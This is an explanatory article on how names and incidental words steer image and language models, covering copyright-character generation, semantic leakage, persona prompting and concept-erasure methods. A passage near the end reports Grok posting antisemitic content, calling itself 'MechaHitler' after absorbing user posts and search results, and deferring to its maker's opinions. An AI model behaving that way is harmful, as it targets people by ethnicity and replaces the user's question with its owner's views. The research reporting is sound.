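The method selects the most typical picture, so it will probably discard Mario if he appears in one of ten pictures of "a mustachioed character", but it will select him if he appears in eight. Chiba-Okabe and Su found that "Italian plumber" seems to be strongly associated with Mario, so for practical use they first have a language model rewrite the prompt in several different ways. Their full system, PREGen, also uses negative prompts. Compared with rewriting and a negative prompt alone, it reduced the chance of generating a copyrighted character by more than half when the prompt was the character's name, and almost eliminated it when the prompt didn't mention the name. Like He and colleagues, they assume that a suitable negative prompt is already available, and the system has to generate several pictures for each one the user receives.

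Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Erase but Preserve*, construct a substitute for each character in advance. They learn a vector for an invented word, "Anchor*", that gives a figure with the character's rough outline but different details. The training minimizes a weighted sum of two terms:

L_S = ‖low(x̂_name) − low(x̂_anchor)‖²

L_D = −‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, anchor)‖²

In the first term, x̂ is the model's prediction of the final picture, given either the name or the invented word, and "low" keeps only its coarse shapes. The term is small when the two predictions have matching outlines. The second term is the usual training error with a minus sign, computed on a reference picture of the character with some noise added. It is lower when the model, given the invented word, restores the character's details poorly.

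When a prompt contains the name, the system lets the model begin the picture normally, then swaps in the substitute once the layout has settled. It also mixes the substitute into the vectors for the closing marker and the padding, which carry much of a prompt's meaning, as Kim and No found for memorized photographs. A model that interprets images recognized the character in 12.7% of pictures made without this mixing, compared with 6.0% of those made with the full method.

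Li and colleagues tested 80 animation characters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which produced recognizable characters in 66.9% of pictures before the change. An ordinary negative prompt reduced this to 11.1% but altered the rest of the scene more. Swapping from the first step reduced it to 3.0% but changed the layout much more. The method also worked on Z-Image, a newer model with a different architecture, where the rate was 7.9%.

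The swap, however, offers no protection against indirect anchoring. It happens only when the prompt contains a term from a prepared list, and "videogame, plumber" contains none unless someone lists those words too. Listing them would replace every videogame plumber with the same substitute.

### What commercial services blocked in 2026

In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (March 2026) tested 14 image generators, 11 of them commercial. Most of the researchers work for Sony AI, part of a group that owns film and game characters. They wrote 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Some prompts gave the name, while others gave a 30- or 60-word description or a list of keywords. For each prompt, they recorded whether the service refused and, if not, whether a vision model recognized a character, celebrity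 or logo in the picture.

| Model | Provider | Prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Titan Image G2 | Amazon | 50% |
| Nova Canvas | Amazon | 37% |
| Gen-4 Image | Runway | 31% |
| GPT Image 1 | OpenAI | 16% |
| DALL·E 3 | OpenAI | 11% |
| Nano Banana | Google | 11% |
| Imagen 3 | Google | 6% |
| Imagen 4 | Google | 5% |
| Three Stability AI models | Stability AI | 1% each |

The three open models, which the researchers ran on their own computers, refused nothing.

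Amazon's two models and Runway's refused about 80% of the prompts that contained a name, including nearly all of those that named a character or celebrity. The named prompts they accepted were mostly for logos. They refused descriptions far less often, so naming a character with these models was no more likely to produce something recognizable than describing it. Across all 14 models, named prompts produced recognizable results about 50% of the time and unnamed prompts 27% to 28%.

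These rates are rough. On a test set of labeled pictures, the vision model used for recognition was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 53.5% for always answering "no". It tended to report protected material where there was none, which would inflate the rates. The descriptions also contained errors, such as giving Wonder Woman golden hair.

Services treated real people differently from characters. Celebrities had the second-lowest refusal rate of the five categories but were by far the least likely to be recognizable in the results. Hoag and colleagues suggest that developers may have removed celebrities from the training data or altered faces in the output. A simpler explanation is that a face is much harder to put into words than a superhero's costume. The description of the actor Daniel Craig mentioned a tall, lean man with short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw, which fits many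 men.

Some services do refuse descriptions of people. Google's Nano Banana refused 39% of the 30-word descriptions of celebrities and 34% of the 60-word ones, but only 4% of the keyword lists. The error message doesn't give a reason, so it is unclear whether a filter recognized the person in the text or in the finished picture. Google's published guidelines mention checks on both, according to Hoag and colleagues.

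The extracted DALL·E instructions show one company's rules in more detail, at least as of 2024. When a prompt referred to a real person, the rewriter had to keep the person's sex and build but change enough to hide their identity, even if the user misspelled the name. It also had to replace revealing titles, so "president" became "politician". Rules like these respond to what the user seems to intend, which a list of blocked names cannot do.

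### The studios' suits against Midjourney

The largest legal dispute over characters involves Midjourney, which Hoag and colleagues did not test. Disney and Universal sued the company in a federal court in Los Angeles on June 11, 2025. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes the case as the first by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company. In their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), the studios allege that Midjourney trained on their works without permission and supplies pictures of Darth Vader or the Minions to any subscriber who asks. They also argue that Midjourney could refuse such prompts or screen the finished pictures, since it already blocks some violence and nudity.

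Several of the allegations concern prompts that name no character. According to Georgetown Law's account of the complaint, the studios say that "black armor with light sword" produced Darth Vader and that "animated toys" produced scenes from *Toy Story*. They make a similar allegation about "popular movie screencap". If the allegation about "animated toys" is accurate, it is the clearest of these examples of indirect anchoring, because someone who types that prompt may have no film in mind. The Vader prompt describes the character fairly closely, and "popular movie screencap" is a request for a picture from an existing film.

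Warner Bros. Discovery filed its own suit against Midjourney on September 4, 2025. The company alleges that the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle" produced images of its characters, as IPWatchdog reports in *Warner Bros. Complaint Alleges Midjourney's Copyright Infringement is 'Systematic' and 'Willful'* (2025). It also claims that Midjourney once stopped subscribers from turning many infringing images into videos and then lifted the block, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Warner Bros sues Midjourney over AI use of copyrighted characters* (2025).

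Examples chosen for a complaint can show that a prompt is able to produce a character, but not how often it does. He and colleagues did not test Midjourney, but they found the same behavior in other models, which makes the allegations plausible.

The court has since combined the two suits. In August 2026 the studios opposed Midjourney's attempt to have part of the case dismissed, as Law360 reports in *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Midjourney relies on a Supreme Court ruling from March that limited the liability of internet providers for their customers' infringement. The studios answer that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. In June a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces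 Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*.

As of mid-October 2026, the judge had not ruled on Midjourney's motion, according to PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases. It reports in *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) that a September 29 court order requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the data, including captions, behind its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. The experts could therefore count how often words such as "animated toys" accompanied pictures from *Toy Story*.

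## Names and irrelevant associations in language models

Language models make the same kind of association. A prompt about a neighbor called Donald can lead a model toward Donald Trump, much as "videogame, plumber" leads an image generator toward Mario. The effect is often harder to notice in text, so researchers usually look for it by comparing a model's answers to two prompts that differ only in a name or a small detail.

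### First names and their famous bearers

In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) studied the first names of people who often appear in the US news. They ended several prompts with each name and recorded the most likely next word according to GPT2-XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. One prompt contained only the name. The others began "A new report from CNN says that", "A newly published biography of" and "I want to introduce you to my best friend,". The table shows some of the results.

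| First name | Name alone | News report | Biography | Best friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald | Trump, 70.8% | Trump, 99.0% | Trump, 93.2% | Trump, 34.1% |
| Hillary | Clinton, 80.9% | Clinton, 91.6% | Clinton, 82.9% | Clinton, 46.5% |
| Bernie | Sanders, 66.8% | Sanders, 95.9% | Sanders, 84.8% | Sanders, 24.9% |
| Marco | Rubio, 15.2% | Rubio, 98.1% | Polo, 68.4% | No surname |
| Elizabeth | No surname | Warren, 90.1% | Taylor, 17.1% | No surname |

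The model often uses context sensibly. "Marco" leads to Marco Rubio in a news report and to Marco Polo in a biography. But when somebody introduces a best friend called Donald, the model gives "Trump" about a third of the probability, even though the speaker almost certainly doesn't mean the president. More common names shared by several well-known people are less tied to one person. After "Robert" alone, the most likely continuation has a probability of only 2.1%.

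These figures don't prove that the model treats every Donald as Trump, because "Trump" could just be the most common surname after "Donald". A second test avoids this problem by using text in which no surname comes next. Shwartz and colleagues generated 50 endings for "Donald is a" and for the same phrase with each of the other names. They removed the names and trained a simple classifier to tell which of two people of the same gender a text was about. On a scale where 1 is perfect, names averaged 0.55 for GPT2-XL, but Bernie scored 0.97, Donald 0.92 and Hillary 0.87, so the model was evidently writing about particular people when given those names. Virginia and Irma also scored high, probably because Virginia is a state and Irma was a much-reported hurricane.

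The endings for "Donald" were also unusually negative, with an average negativity score of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for all names. Fame doesn't fully explain this, since the name with the most negative endings from GPT2-XL was Alice.

A model's associations with a name can cause it to answer questions incorrectly. Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 question templates with slots for two names and counted how often swapping the names changed which slot a model chose. For example, if a passage says that Hillary lent Mary a book and the question is who owns it, the answer should be the lender, whichever woman that is. A version of the language model RoBERTa trained on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, changed its choice in 9.8% of swaps overall and in 34.6% of those involving "Hillary".

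The same model trained on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about which person or thing a sentence refers to, changed its choice in only 2.5% of swaps. Shwartz and colleagues suspect that it learned to ignore who a name usually refers to because the puzzles contain many arbitrary names. Adding school reading exams to the training reduced the rate to 0.2%. The same exams helped the SQuAD version less, lowering its rate only to 7.7%.

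The original training text matters too. Averaged over the four prompts, GPT2-XL, trained on web pages, completed 45% of the news figures' names with the expected surname. TransformerXL, trained on Wikipedia, did so for 15%, and the first GPT model, trained on fiction, for 5%. For historical figures, TransformerXL led with 42%, ahead of GPT2-XL with 34%. The models also differ in size and design, but those differences would not easily explain why the ranking reverses between news and history.

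### When the meaning of a name leaks

A name can influence a model's answer even if it doesn't refer to anyone famous. When asked to continue "His name is Cedar. His friend lives in a", a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 wrote "treehouse". When the name was Ocean, it wrote "houseboat". In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call it semantic leakage when an irrelevant word in the prompt influences the content of the answer. Here, the irrelevant word is a name that is also an ordinary noun.

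To measure it, they paired each test prompt with a control prompt that lacked the irrelevant word, which they call the concept. "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" has the control "His favorite food is". They turned the concept and both answers into vectors and compared them. A pair's score ℓ is

ℓ = 1 if sim(concept, test answer) > sim(concept, control answer)

ℓ = 0 if sim(concept, test answer) < sim(concept, control answer)

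ℓ = 0.5 if the two similarities are equal

The Leak-Rate is the average of ℓ over all pairs, as a percentage. Suppose GPT-4o answers the koala prompt with "eucalyptus leaves", as it did in the study, and the control prompt with "pizza". Eucalyptus is closer to koalas than pizza is, so the pair scores 1. If seven pairs out of ten score 1, two are ties and one scores 0, the Leak-Rate is (7 + 2 × 0.5) / 10, or 80%.

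If the concept made no difference, each answer would be equally likely to be the closer one, and the Leak-Rate would be about 50%. If a share f of the answers moves toward the concept and the rest fall evenly on either side, the Leak-Rate is f + (1 − f)/2. A rate of 75% then means that half of the answers leaked, not three-quarters. The score also ignores the size of the difference, so a slight shift toward the concept counts as much as a large one.

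Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 test prompts about animals, food, colors, jobs, names and other subjects. They ran the prompts on 13 models, three from OpenAI and ten from the Llama family, and measured similarity in three ways. Every model leaked by every measure, at rates between 61% and 86%. The rate depends heavily on the measure. GPT-4o scored 70%, 77% and 85% on the three measures, which by the formula above would mean that about 40% to 70% of its answers moved toward the concept.

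Human judgments also showed leakage, though somewhat less. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study decided which of two answers was more closely related to the concept. For the largest tuned Llama 3 model, their judgments gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, while the automatic measures gave 71% to 77%. Leakage also appeared with prompts that native speakers had translated into Chinese and Hebrew.

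In a longer text, a name can shape the whole plot. When Gonen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a short story about a child named Coral, it set the story in a seaside town with seashells, crabs and dolphins. For 23 such names, the Leak-Rate was between 61% and 79%, even after the researchers deleted the names from the stories.

### Why tuned models leak more

In Gonen and colleagues' tests, the training that turns a language model into an assistant increased these irrelevant associations. The table compares each Llama model before and after that training, using a similarity measure called BERTScore.

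| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |

The increase was statistically significant for every model except Llama 2 13B. (The numbers in the model names are billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.) Gonen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that tuning rewards answers that seem specific and informative, and "treehouse" is more specific than "house". Llama models also tended to leak more when the program picked likelier words, so the leakage isn't a result of random choices, and the association is often the model's likeliest output.

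Model size also seems to matter. In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) tested four tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on the original prompts and on 720 new ones about colors. On the color prompts, the smallest model had a Leak-Rate of about 61% by both measures, compared with 77% and 80% for the 3B model and 73% and 66% for the 7B model.

The 3B model's high scores are misleading because it often just repeated the color. After a sentence about a cake with "tangerine orange" icing, it made the candles tangerine orange too. The smallest model scored low because it hardly used earlier words, which would also make it miss relevant ones. In one prompt about a house, it continued "She saw a" with a tree in the yard whatever the house's color. The 7B model's continuation changed with the color, and a chestnut brown house led to a squirrel on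 the roof.

### Leakage between different people

Leakage may be an exaggerated form of ordinary inference. A model that reads that Henry likes koalas might infer that he is an animal lover with unusual tastes, and choose a favorite food for him to match. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this idea in *Guilt by Association* by saying that someone other than Henry likes koalas.

They wrote 246 prompts, each in three versions:

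- "He likes koalas. His favorite food is"
- "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is"
- "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"

The researchers ran all 738 prompts on nine models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and the tuned and untuned versions of four smaller open models. Every model still had a Leak-Rate well above 50% in the third version, and four leaked more with two different people than with one. Because the third version says nothing about Michael's tastes, this suggests that leakage doesn't depend on a profile of Henry.

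This rules out the hypothesis that a model leaks only because it is inferring what one person is like, since the word's presence in the prompt is enough. The behavior is still somewhat reasonable as a prediction of text. A writer who mentions koalas and then Michael's favorite food probably has some reason for putting the sentences together, and a model trained to predict the next word will have learned that neighboring sentences usually share a subject. The experiment doesn't show which of the text's other regularities produces the link.

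Chen and colleagues then replaced koalas with things that carry gender stereotypes. In the direct condition, for example, a person shopped at a cosmetics store, while in the indirect condition the person walked past it. The models then had to name the person's likely gender. Indirect mentions of stereotypically female things raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all 124 stereotyped concepts, the indirect condition shifted answers 73% as much as the direct one. A test that covers only what a prompt states about a person would miss this effect.

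### Telling a model to keep a word out

A user who notices leakage may try to stop it by telling the model to ignore the word. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) shows that this can work badly. A model was given a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told not to mention or hint at it, and asked to write a short story. The same model then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In another condition, the model was told to actively avoid any themes, images or words associated with the secret.

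| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid anything associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

None of the stories contained the secret word, but the word affected their setting and imagery. In a story with the secret "lighthouse", an old man climbed a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The stronger instruction pushed the stories in the opposite direction. With "patience" as the secret, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives away too fast. Scores far below 50% also show an influence, because a guesser can be wrong that consistently only if the stories differ systematically. Only DeepSeek's stories were close to neutral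 under the stronger instruction.

The influence depends on how much freedom the task leaves the model. Short jokes didn't leak the secret word, since the models tended to tell the same few jokes whatever the word was. Claude Opus 4.6 told one about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. Leakage also depended on model size. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while the guesser was right 84% of the time for one with 70 billion.

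A secret word is more prominent than a name a user mentions in passing, so these rates probably overstate the effect of an incidental detail. Even so, "don't make it about the sea" is probably a poor way to get an ordinary story about Coral. Naming a different subject may work better. When Holtzman and West told the models to focus on a second, unrelated word, the guesser's accuracy on Llama 4's secrets fell to 51%, about chance, but the second word leaked instead.

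### When the association is welcome

Users often want a model to draw on associations. A parent who asks for a bedtime story about Coral may be delighted by the dolphins, and novelists regularly choose names for what they suggest. Smilga argues that leakage can make writing richer and more coherent, and Gonen and colleagues accept that it isn't necessarily good or bad. Their test prompts also give the model very little context. "His favorite food is" has no correct completion, so "eucalyptus leaves" is odd but hardly less accurate than "pizza".

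The reply is convincing for tasks like these, where many answers are acceptable. It doesn't apply to questions with a right answer, such as the reading tests in which swapping two names changed a model's choice. It is also less convincing when a user makes many requests. One seaside story about Coral is charming, but a publisher who orders a hundred stories and gets a gardener every time a child is called Forest has a problem, and reading only one of the stories wouldn't reveal it.

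The Leak-Rate can't separate the welcome cases from the others because it measures only similarity. It even counts a sensible reference back to the prompt as leakage. In one of Smilga's examples, the prompt says that a house was painted green, and the model continues "She saw a" with "green house".

### Names as signs of age, gender and race

Most first names have no single famous bearer and no meaning as ordinary words, but they carry information about the people who usually have them. Image generators use this information when they invent a face for an unknown name. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models use it too. They gave small open models sentences with a blank, such as one about someone attending a 20th high school reunion, and asked which of two first names fit better. The names were among the 500 most popular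 for American girls and boys in the 1980s or the 2010s.

Over 300,000 answers, the models tended to choose names that were more popular and more typical of women, older people and White people. Gender had the largest effect among these traits. Putting a typically male name second multiplied the odds of choosing the first name by 1.3 to 2.2, depending on the model. The order of the names mattered more than anything about the names themselves, since the models favored whichever came first by a factor of 2.5 to 22.

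How strongly a model seems to prefer older names depends on which sentences the researchers wrote. Several of the published sentences describe adults, including one about a 45th birthday and one about retirement savings. A person born in the 1980s fits these better than a child does, so choosing the older name is a reasonable inference. The Llama model instead leaned slightly toward younger names and away from White ones. The paper mentions six models but lists five, and gives different versions of two of them in different tables.

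These demographic associations have a different source from the association between Donald and Trump. A model that continues "Donald" with "Trump" has treated the name as referring to one particular man, and more context about the neighbor can correct this error by showing that he isn't the president. A model that gives the 45th birthday to someone with a name from the 1980s has used a pattern across a large population. This inference involves no mistaken identity to correct, and it may be right for most people with the name but wrong for the person in question.

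### Answering as somebody else

Users also name people on purpose, by telling a model to answer as Charles Darwin or to write like Muhammad Ali. The name then works as a very short description of a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why such a short description can change a model's output so much. To predict documents well, a model has to learn how a wide range of people and fictional characters speak and behave. Later training strengthens one of these characters, the helpful assistant. On this view, a name or a distinctive trait shifts the model toward another character and that character's opinions, manner and historical period.

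A model can learn to associate a behavior with a name without seeing examples of that behavior. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many sentences stating that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although that training had included no examples of German answers. Marks and colleagues' account fits this result well, but they are unsure how completely it explains assistants.

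A user who names a person in a prompt may want only some of the associations the name brings. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) assigned 90 personas to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and told it to copy each person's writing style and words. They then asked it to comment on countries, religions, professions and other subjects, and used an automatic tool to score the answers for toxicity from 0 to 1.

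| Persona | Average toxicity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.11 |
| "A good person" | 0.06 |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 |
| Dictators | 0.40 |
| Nelson Mandela | 0.13 |
| Winston Churchill | 0.23 |
| Richard Nixon | 0.35 |

The instruction mentioned only style, but the answers also seem to reflect each person's reputation. An older OpenAI model estimated how likely each person was to be "bad", and these estimates had a correlation of 0.7 with the toxicity of the answers, which accounts for about half of the variation between personas. The result doesn't show that the real people spoke this way. Muhammad Ali's persona was about three times as toxic as the default, perhaps because the model extended his taunting of opponents in the ring to subjects he never talked about that way.

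The absolute scores are inflated because most prompts asked for something negative, such as "Say something bad about" a country, and the researchers kept the most toxic of five answers. With the neutral wording "Say something about", average toxicity fell from 0.28 to 0.17, though more than 8% of answers still scored above 0.5. The model dates from March 2023, so the study is better evidence that a name's reputation can affect a model's answers than of how current assistants behave.

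### Personas without a name

A model can also adopt a persona when the prompt never names the person, much as an image generator draws Mario from "videogame, plumber". In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B first-person questions and answers about somebody's life, without the name. They then asked the model for its name, birthplace, period, occupation and most important person. Another model judged whether the answers matched the intended figure. The 15 personas included Darwin, Marie Curie, Nixon and five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

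| Facts in the prompt | Answers that matched the persona |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 10.4% |
| 10 | 25.1% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% |

By comparison, a prompt that stated the person's identity, period, style and limits of knowledge succeeded every time. That prompt contained much more than a bare name, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the name.

Results with 32 facts varied widely around the average. Famous figures reached 80% to 100%, while some obscure ones stayed at 0%. A collection of small facts can identify Darwin because a great deal of text connects those facts to him, but the same number of facts doesn't identify someone about whom little has been written. None of the facts needs to be revealing on its own, so a filter that searches a prompt for names would miss a persona evoked this way.

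Sturgeon and colleagues also asked whether a model that speaks as Darwin starts to treat his mistaken beliefs as facts. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. They scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. For each persona, they then trained a copy of the model further on 300 in-character answers. The copies identified themselves as the right person 98% of the time, but the probe's score rose by only 0.05 for claims that were accepted in the person's lifetime and are now considered false.

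The models' behavior was consistent with this. After a model asserted one of these outdated claims, the researchers asked whether it was sure and said that many experts disagreed. It defended the claim only 14% of the time, and often took it back while still speaking as the historical figure. The persona therefore mostly changed what the model wrote, and the modern fact remained available to it. A more intensive form of character training raised the defense rate to 62% and moved the probe's scores further, so this separation is not guaranteed. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probe may detect how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model treats it as true.

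### How Grok came to call itself "MechaHitler"

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler". The story comes from two separate episodes, and xAI gave a different explanation for each.

The first began on July 8, when Grok published a series of antisemitic posts. One of them identified a person in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg" and treated the surname as significant. CBS News reported that when users asked Grok to explain, it referred to a meme about people with surnames that are often Jewish. According to PolitiFact, the name came from a troll account. Grok had therefore based a conclusion about an ethnic group on a surname that may not have belonged to the person behind the account. The Intercept (2025) reported that Grok also called itself "MechaHitler" during this series of posts.

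xAI apologized late that Friday. It blamed an update containing outdated code that had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. On this account, the immediate cause was text that the system took in while it was running.

The second episode involved Grok 4, then xAI's newest model. On July 15, xAI said that Grok 4 had no surname and searched the internet when users asked for one. The search found a viral meme about Grok having called itself "MechaHitler", according to the company's statement, which Willison (2025) quotes on a technology blog. Grok 4 then answered with that name, which came from reports of an earlier failure.

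Web search can explain only the second episode, because the meme it found was about Grok's earlier posts and so can't have caused them. Outsiders can't tell what training contributed to the first episode without seeing the prompts and posts that Grok received that day. A model can't write about the surname meme or Hitler without having learned something about them, either in training or from posts in front of it. In its explanation, xAI discusses only the posts and doesn't say where the word "MechaHitler" came from.

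The second episode shows that a strong association can form without further training. Before July 8, a search for Grok's surname would presumably not have turned up "MechaHitler". A week later, enough people had written about the name for it to look like an answer. An assistant with web access can pick up such an association as soon as the pages exist, but a model without web access can learn it only from new training data.

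xAI described a related problem in the same statement. When users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion. But it knew that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said on the subject and tried to match that. Here the name of its maker supplied an opinion that the user had not asked for. xAI responded to both problems by changing Grok's prompts, which can alter when the model searches and what it does with the results but doesn't change what it learned in training.

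## How a name is erased from an image model

Filters and prompt rewriting, like xAI's new instructions for Grok, don't change the trained model itself, and anyone who downloads an image generator can run it without them. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images that users could easily switch off.

Training a new model on cleaner data takes a lot of computation and may not work well. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) that Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on data without explicit images. On 4,703 test prompts, it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

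Concept erasure changes an existing model, or the way it generates pictures, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, which can be a person, character, style or object. Three methods from 2023 and 2024 introduced the main ways of erasing concepts by changing a model's weights, and newer studies mostly extend these methods or use them for comparison.

### Training the model away from a name

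The method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept and no photographs. It starts with two copies of the model, keeps one fixed and trains the other. To erase Tom Cruise, the copy in training first generates a half-finished picture from his name. The fixed copy predicts the noise in this picture twice, once with the name c and once without it. Training then moves the other copy's prediction for the name toward

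ε_old(z) − η × (ε_old(z, c) − ε_old(z))

where η sets the strength and is usually 1. The difference in brackets is the one that classifier-free guidance multiplies, but here it has a minus sign.

Suppose the fixed copy predicts 0.2 for one number in the array without the name and 0.5 with it, so the name raises the prediction by 0.3. At η = 1, the training target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the name now lowers the prediction by the same amount. Guidance amplifies this reversal. At a guidance weight of 7, the original model's guided prediction is 0.2 + 7 × 0.3 = 2.3, and the trained copy's is 0.2 − 7 × 0.3 = −1.9, provided that its prediction without a prompt hasn't changed.

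With exact predictions, the new model would generate images in proportion to

p_old(image) / p_old(name | image)^η

At η = 1, if one picture is ten times as likely as another to have the caption "Tom Cruise", erasing the name divides the first picture's probability relative to the second by ten.

Training takes 1,000 steps and produces a new set of weights. The result depends on which weights the training is allowed to change. When Gandikota and colleagues trained only the cross-attention layers, Van Gogh's style disappeared from pictures whose prompts named him, and other artists' styles hardly changed. When they trained the remaining layers instead, parts of his style also disappeared from pictures in other styles. They recommend training the cross-attention layers to erase artists' names and the remaining layers to erase nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

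ESD's training target specifies what to move away from but not what to draw instead. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used ESD to erase 100 celebrities and found that prompts with their names produced fewer pictures of faces, so a user who asked for Tom Cruise might not get a person at all.

*Obliviate* (2026) still uses this target, applying it to autoregressive image models, which build a picture from a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text. Larger values of η generally erased more but lowered image quality, and the best setting varied by model.

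### Redirecting a name with a formula

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced training with a calculation that takes less than a minute. Their method, UCE, requires a list of names to erase, a replacement concept for each, and a list of names to protect. It changes only the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn a token's vector into a key and a value. For each of these matrices, it finds the new version W that minimizes

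Σ ‖W·c − W_old·r‖² + Σ ‖W·p − W_old·p‖²

The first sum covers the erased names, where c is each name's vector and r is the vector of its replacement. This sum is small when the new matrix gives each name the output that the old matrix gave its replacement. The second sum covers the protected names p and is small when their outputs stay the same.

The problem has an exact solution, called a closed form, so the computer doesn't have to approach the answer through repeated training steps:

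W = (Σ W_old·r·cᵀ + Σ W_old·p·pᵀ) × (Σ c·cᵀ + Σ p·pᵀ)⁻¹

The first factor pairs each input vector with the output it should now have. The second corrects for overlap between the input vectors, which matters because the vectors for two actors' names are likely to be similar.

The UCE researchers used "art" as the replacement for an artist's name. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used "person" for celebrities. If a name has several tokens, UCE redirects the last one, so erasing Tom Cruise redirects the vector for "cruise" to the output for "person". As with "foster" after "Jodie", this vector differs from the one for "cruise" in "a cruise ship", so the edit should affect images of cruise ships less than images of the actor.

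An example with invented vectors shows how erasing one name affects other words. Each vector has two numbers, though real token vectors have hundreds, and the old matrix leaves every vector unchanged. The edit erases "Tom Cruise" and protects "Jason Statham".

| Word or name | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Cruise (erased) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Jason Statham (protected) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
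| An actor on neither list | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.45, 0.95) |
| "person" (the replacement) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

The edit does exactly what the lists require, but it also moves the unlisted actor toward "person" and changes the output for "person". Having more numbers in each vector leaves more room to avoid such changes, though the formula still protects only what is listed.

### Choosing the replacement

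Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that the concept chosen to replace an erased one affects both how well the erasure works and how much else it damages. They chose 25 kinds of object in five groups (dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment), erased one at a time, and generated 500 pictures of each kind. They checked whether an image classifier's top five labels for each picture included the right object.

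Redirecting "English springer", a dog breed, to an empty prompt also made the model worse at drawing other breeds. Most unrelated objects were unaffected. The exceptions were bell cotes and oboes, which the model had drawn correctly only about 60% of the time before the change.

The researchers then compared seven replacements for one concept in each group. A synonym harmed neighboring concepts the least but also erased the least, because the model kept drawing almost the same thing. Unrelated concepts harmed the neighbors about as much as an empty prompt did. Apart from synonyms, close relatives preserved the neighbors best, such as "moving van" for "garbage truck".

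Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, looks for such a relative automatically. While the training adjusts the weights to minimize a loss, a second search picks the replacement r that maximizes it:

‖ε_new(c) − ε_old(r)‖² + λ × ‖ε_new(r) − ε_old(r)‖²

The first term is large when the replacement differs from the erased concept, which rules out synonyms. The second is large when the edit disturbs the replacement, which happens mostly when the two concepts are closely related. The weight λ balances the two terms. The replacement can be a mixture of several concepts.

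By the same logic, the best replacement for Tom Cruise might be another actor of about his age. But a prompt with Cruise's name would then produce the other actor's face, which shifts the problem to someone else. Using "person" as the replacement avoids this, though it may damage the model's images of other celebrities. None of the 25 test concepts was a person, so the extent of that damage is unclear.

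### Measuring the result

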